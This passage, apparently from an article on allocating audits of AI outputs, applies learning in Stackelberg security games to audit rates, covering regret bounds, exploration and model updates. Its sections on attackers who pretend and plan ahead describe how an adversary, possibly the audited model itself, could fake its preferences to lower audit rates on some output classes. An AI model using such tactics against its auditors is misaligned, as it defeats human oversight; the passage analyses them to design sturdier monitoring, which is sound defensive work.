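| Haghtalab and colleagues | One, unchanging | Target attacked | *n* trials |
| Balcan and colleagues | Changing, known types | Attacker's type | √(*T* *n*² *k* log *nk*) |
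| Balcan and colleagues | Changing, known types | Target attacked | *T*^(2/3) *nk* (log *nk*)^(1/3) |
| Chen and colleagues | Changing, several at once, known types | Total payoff | √*T*, for a given game |

When regret grows with √*T*, halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. When it grows with *T*^(2/3), it takes eight times as many. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √*T* growth in their model. (*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* reaches the same growth rate for an auditor who doesn't know the mix of applicants.)

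These guarantees take a long time to become useful. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) notes that Balcan and colleagues' algorithm is too slow to run on large games, and offers a faster one for a defender who learns each attacker's type. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret over *T* rounds with *k* attacker types is at most 2√(*k*/*T*). For two types, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.1 takes 800 rounds, or more than two years if the team sets new rates once a day. The bound covers the worst possible sequence of attackers, so learning may be faster in practice.

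The list of types also has to be complete. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, every algorithm can have regret that grows in proportion to *T*, in which case the average regret per round never approaches zero.

### Is a quiet class safe?

Airport police find out about an attack wherever it happens, but an auditor of AI outputs mostly sees violations in the outputs it audits. This is even less information than the "target attacked" feedback in the table provides, and it slows learning considerably. In the search for the best merge rate, with one violation a day, the team would wait an average of three to eight days at each setting to catch one. Ten trials would take about seven weeks.

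It also distorts the counts. Suppose that over 110 days at the original rates, the AI commits 10 violations in merges and 100 in analyses. The team can expect to find about 6.4 in merges and 9.1 in analyses, so the two classes look similar. Dividing each count by its audit rate corrects this on average, which gives 6.4/0.636 ≈ 10 for merges and 9.1/0.091 = 100 for analyses. If reviewers miss some of the violations in the outputs they audit, the team also has to divide by the recognition rate.

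No such correction exists for the emails, because the team audits none of them.

Moving audits to wherever they find the most violations can preserve this kind of mistake. Suppose two classes are the same size and contain equally many violations, but a team audits the first at twice the rate of the second. The team finds twice as many violations in the first class. If it divides each month's audits in proportion to the previous month's finds, it will keep the two-to-one split indefinitely.

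The team therefore has to keep exploring by doing some audits to gather information rather than to prevent harm. If an attacker moves to emails and commits one violation a day, raising the audit floor for emails from 1% to 5% cuts the average wait for the first catch from 100 days to 20, but raises the worst-case harm from a single violation from 3.68 to 3.86. The higher floor is probably worth it when the team has little idea what an email violation could do.

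Exploration can become rarer as evidence accumulates, but it shouldn't stop, because the team could then miss an attacker who arrives later. In the version of Balcan and colleagues' algorithm that learns only from which targets are attacked, the number of exploratory rounds grows roughly with *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the total number of rounds. If 10% of the first 1,000 rounds are exploratory, the share over a million rounds is about 1%.

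### Attackers who pretend

An attacker who knows that the auditor is learning its payoffs may act as if it had different ones. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker gains 3 from target A and only 1 from target B. Against an honest attacker, the defender learns to protect A three-quarters of the time, and its expected loss is 0.25. If the attacker instead acts as though both targets were worth 1, the defender learns to split its protection equally. The attacker then strikes A, which doubles its expected gain from 0.75 to 1.5 and the defender's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.5.

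An attacker free to imitate any type can provably always do best by leading the defender to its worst-case policy, which the defender could have calculated without learning anything about the attacker. In the coding example, such imitation would raise the attacker's payoff from 1.75 to 2.29 and the reviewer's expected loss from 2.5 to 2.86.

The damage is limited here because the reviewer knows its own losses. A team that estimates *harm* from attacks is more exposed. In the running example, an attacker could act as though analyses were worth 8 when they are worth 4. If the team concluded that analyses do 8 units of harm, it would cut the audit rate for merges to 33.3%, and the attacker could then do 6.67 units of harm with a merge. The team should therefore estimate harm from its own evidence, such as what each output has permission to change, and use attacks only to learn what attackers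 prefer.

Gan, Guo and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the two-target example, the defender could announce that whenever equal protection looks best, it will protect B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker pretending to value both targets equally would then have to strike B, for an expected gain of about 0.5. It would get 0.75 by being honest, so it would no longer benefit from this particular pretence.

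*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea when the defender has a list of possible adversary types and a probability for each. In its example, a poacher who mainly wants animals from one area imitates a poacher who values two areas equally, which reduces the defender's average payoff from 0.25 to 0. A policy that slightly changes the response to the imitated type raises the payoff back to 0.2475. Finding even a good approximation of the best such policy is NP-hard in general, but the problem is manageable for a small, fixed number of types.

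Both papers assume that the attacker keeps pretending after the defender sets its rates. An attacker could instead stop pretending and attack wherever it gains most, though the defender would then know that something was wrong.

### Attackers who plan ahead

Pretending means giving up something now to get lower audit rates later. A malicious user with many accounts might do this. A model in training is less likely to learn to pretend if the reward for each output depends only on that output, because the model then gets no reward for influencing later audits.

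Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the temptation by making the defender slow to react. Their attacker values a payoff one round later at a fraction *γ* of its present value. If each observation can't affect the defender's policy for *D* rounds, misleading the defender earns the attacker at most *γ*^*D*/(1 − *γ*) in present value. To hold the attacker to within *ε* of its best immediate payoff, a long enough delay is

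*D* = log(1/((1 − *γ*)*ε*)) / (1 − *γ*).

With payoffs between 0 and 1 and *ε* = 0.01, the delay is about 70 rounds for *γ* = 0.9 and about 920 for *γ* = 0.99. The learning method also has to tolerate small departures from the attacker's best response, and the paper's method does. Its regret grows only with *n* × (log *T* + 1/(1 − *γ*)), ignoring smaller factors, so a patient attacker adds a long delay but doesn't prevent learning. The model excludes an attacker who cares equally about every future round, because *γ* would be 1 and no finite delay would be long enough.

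For an audit team, this favours changing the rates in scheduled batches, perhaps once a month, over adjusting them after every find. But the team would then react slowly to real changes. It could keep some reviewers in reserve for urgent problems, which would let it audit one class more without immediately cutting audits of another.

### Does a new model version erase what the team has learned?

Some of what the team has learned still applies to a new version of the model. Deleting a database does the same harm whichever version does it, and malicious users still want what they wanted before. But the new version may break rules in different situations, planted instructions may hijack it more or less easily, and reviewers may be better or worse at recognizing its violations.

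*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) studies a defender who sees some information about each situation before acting. In an audit, this could include the model version. The paper shows that no-regret learning is possible only if the set of rules the defender considers for linking this information to attacker types is not too complex. If any version could behave in any way, records from earlier versions would not help predict the next one's behavior. Reusing old rates is easier to justify for a small update to the same model than for a model trained from scratch, but a team can't use the theorem to determine how similar two real versions are.

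Pooling old and new records can hide a change in the violation rate. Suppose the team found no violations in 1,000 audits of the old version's emails, and the new version breaks a rule in 2% of emails. After 100 audits of the new version, the team will probably have found about two violations. That is a rate of about 2% in the new records alone, but less than 0.2% in the pooled records.

A team could keep its harm estimates, return to audit rates that work across a range of attacker payoffs, and raise its minimum rates for the first few weeks after a release. How much further learning is worthwhile depends on how often new versions arrive. If the search for the best merge rate takes seven weeks and a new version comes out every two months, the team would use the result for less than two weeks before checking it again.
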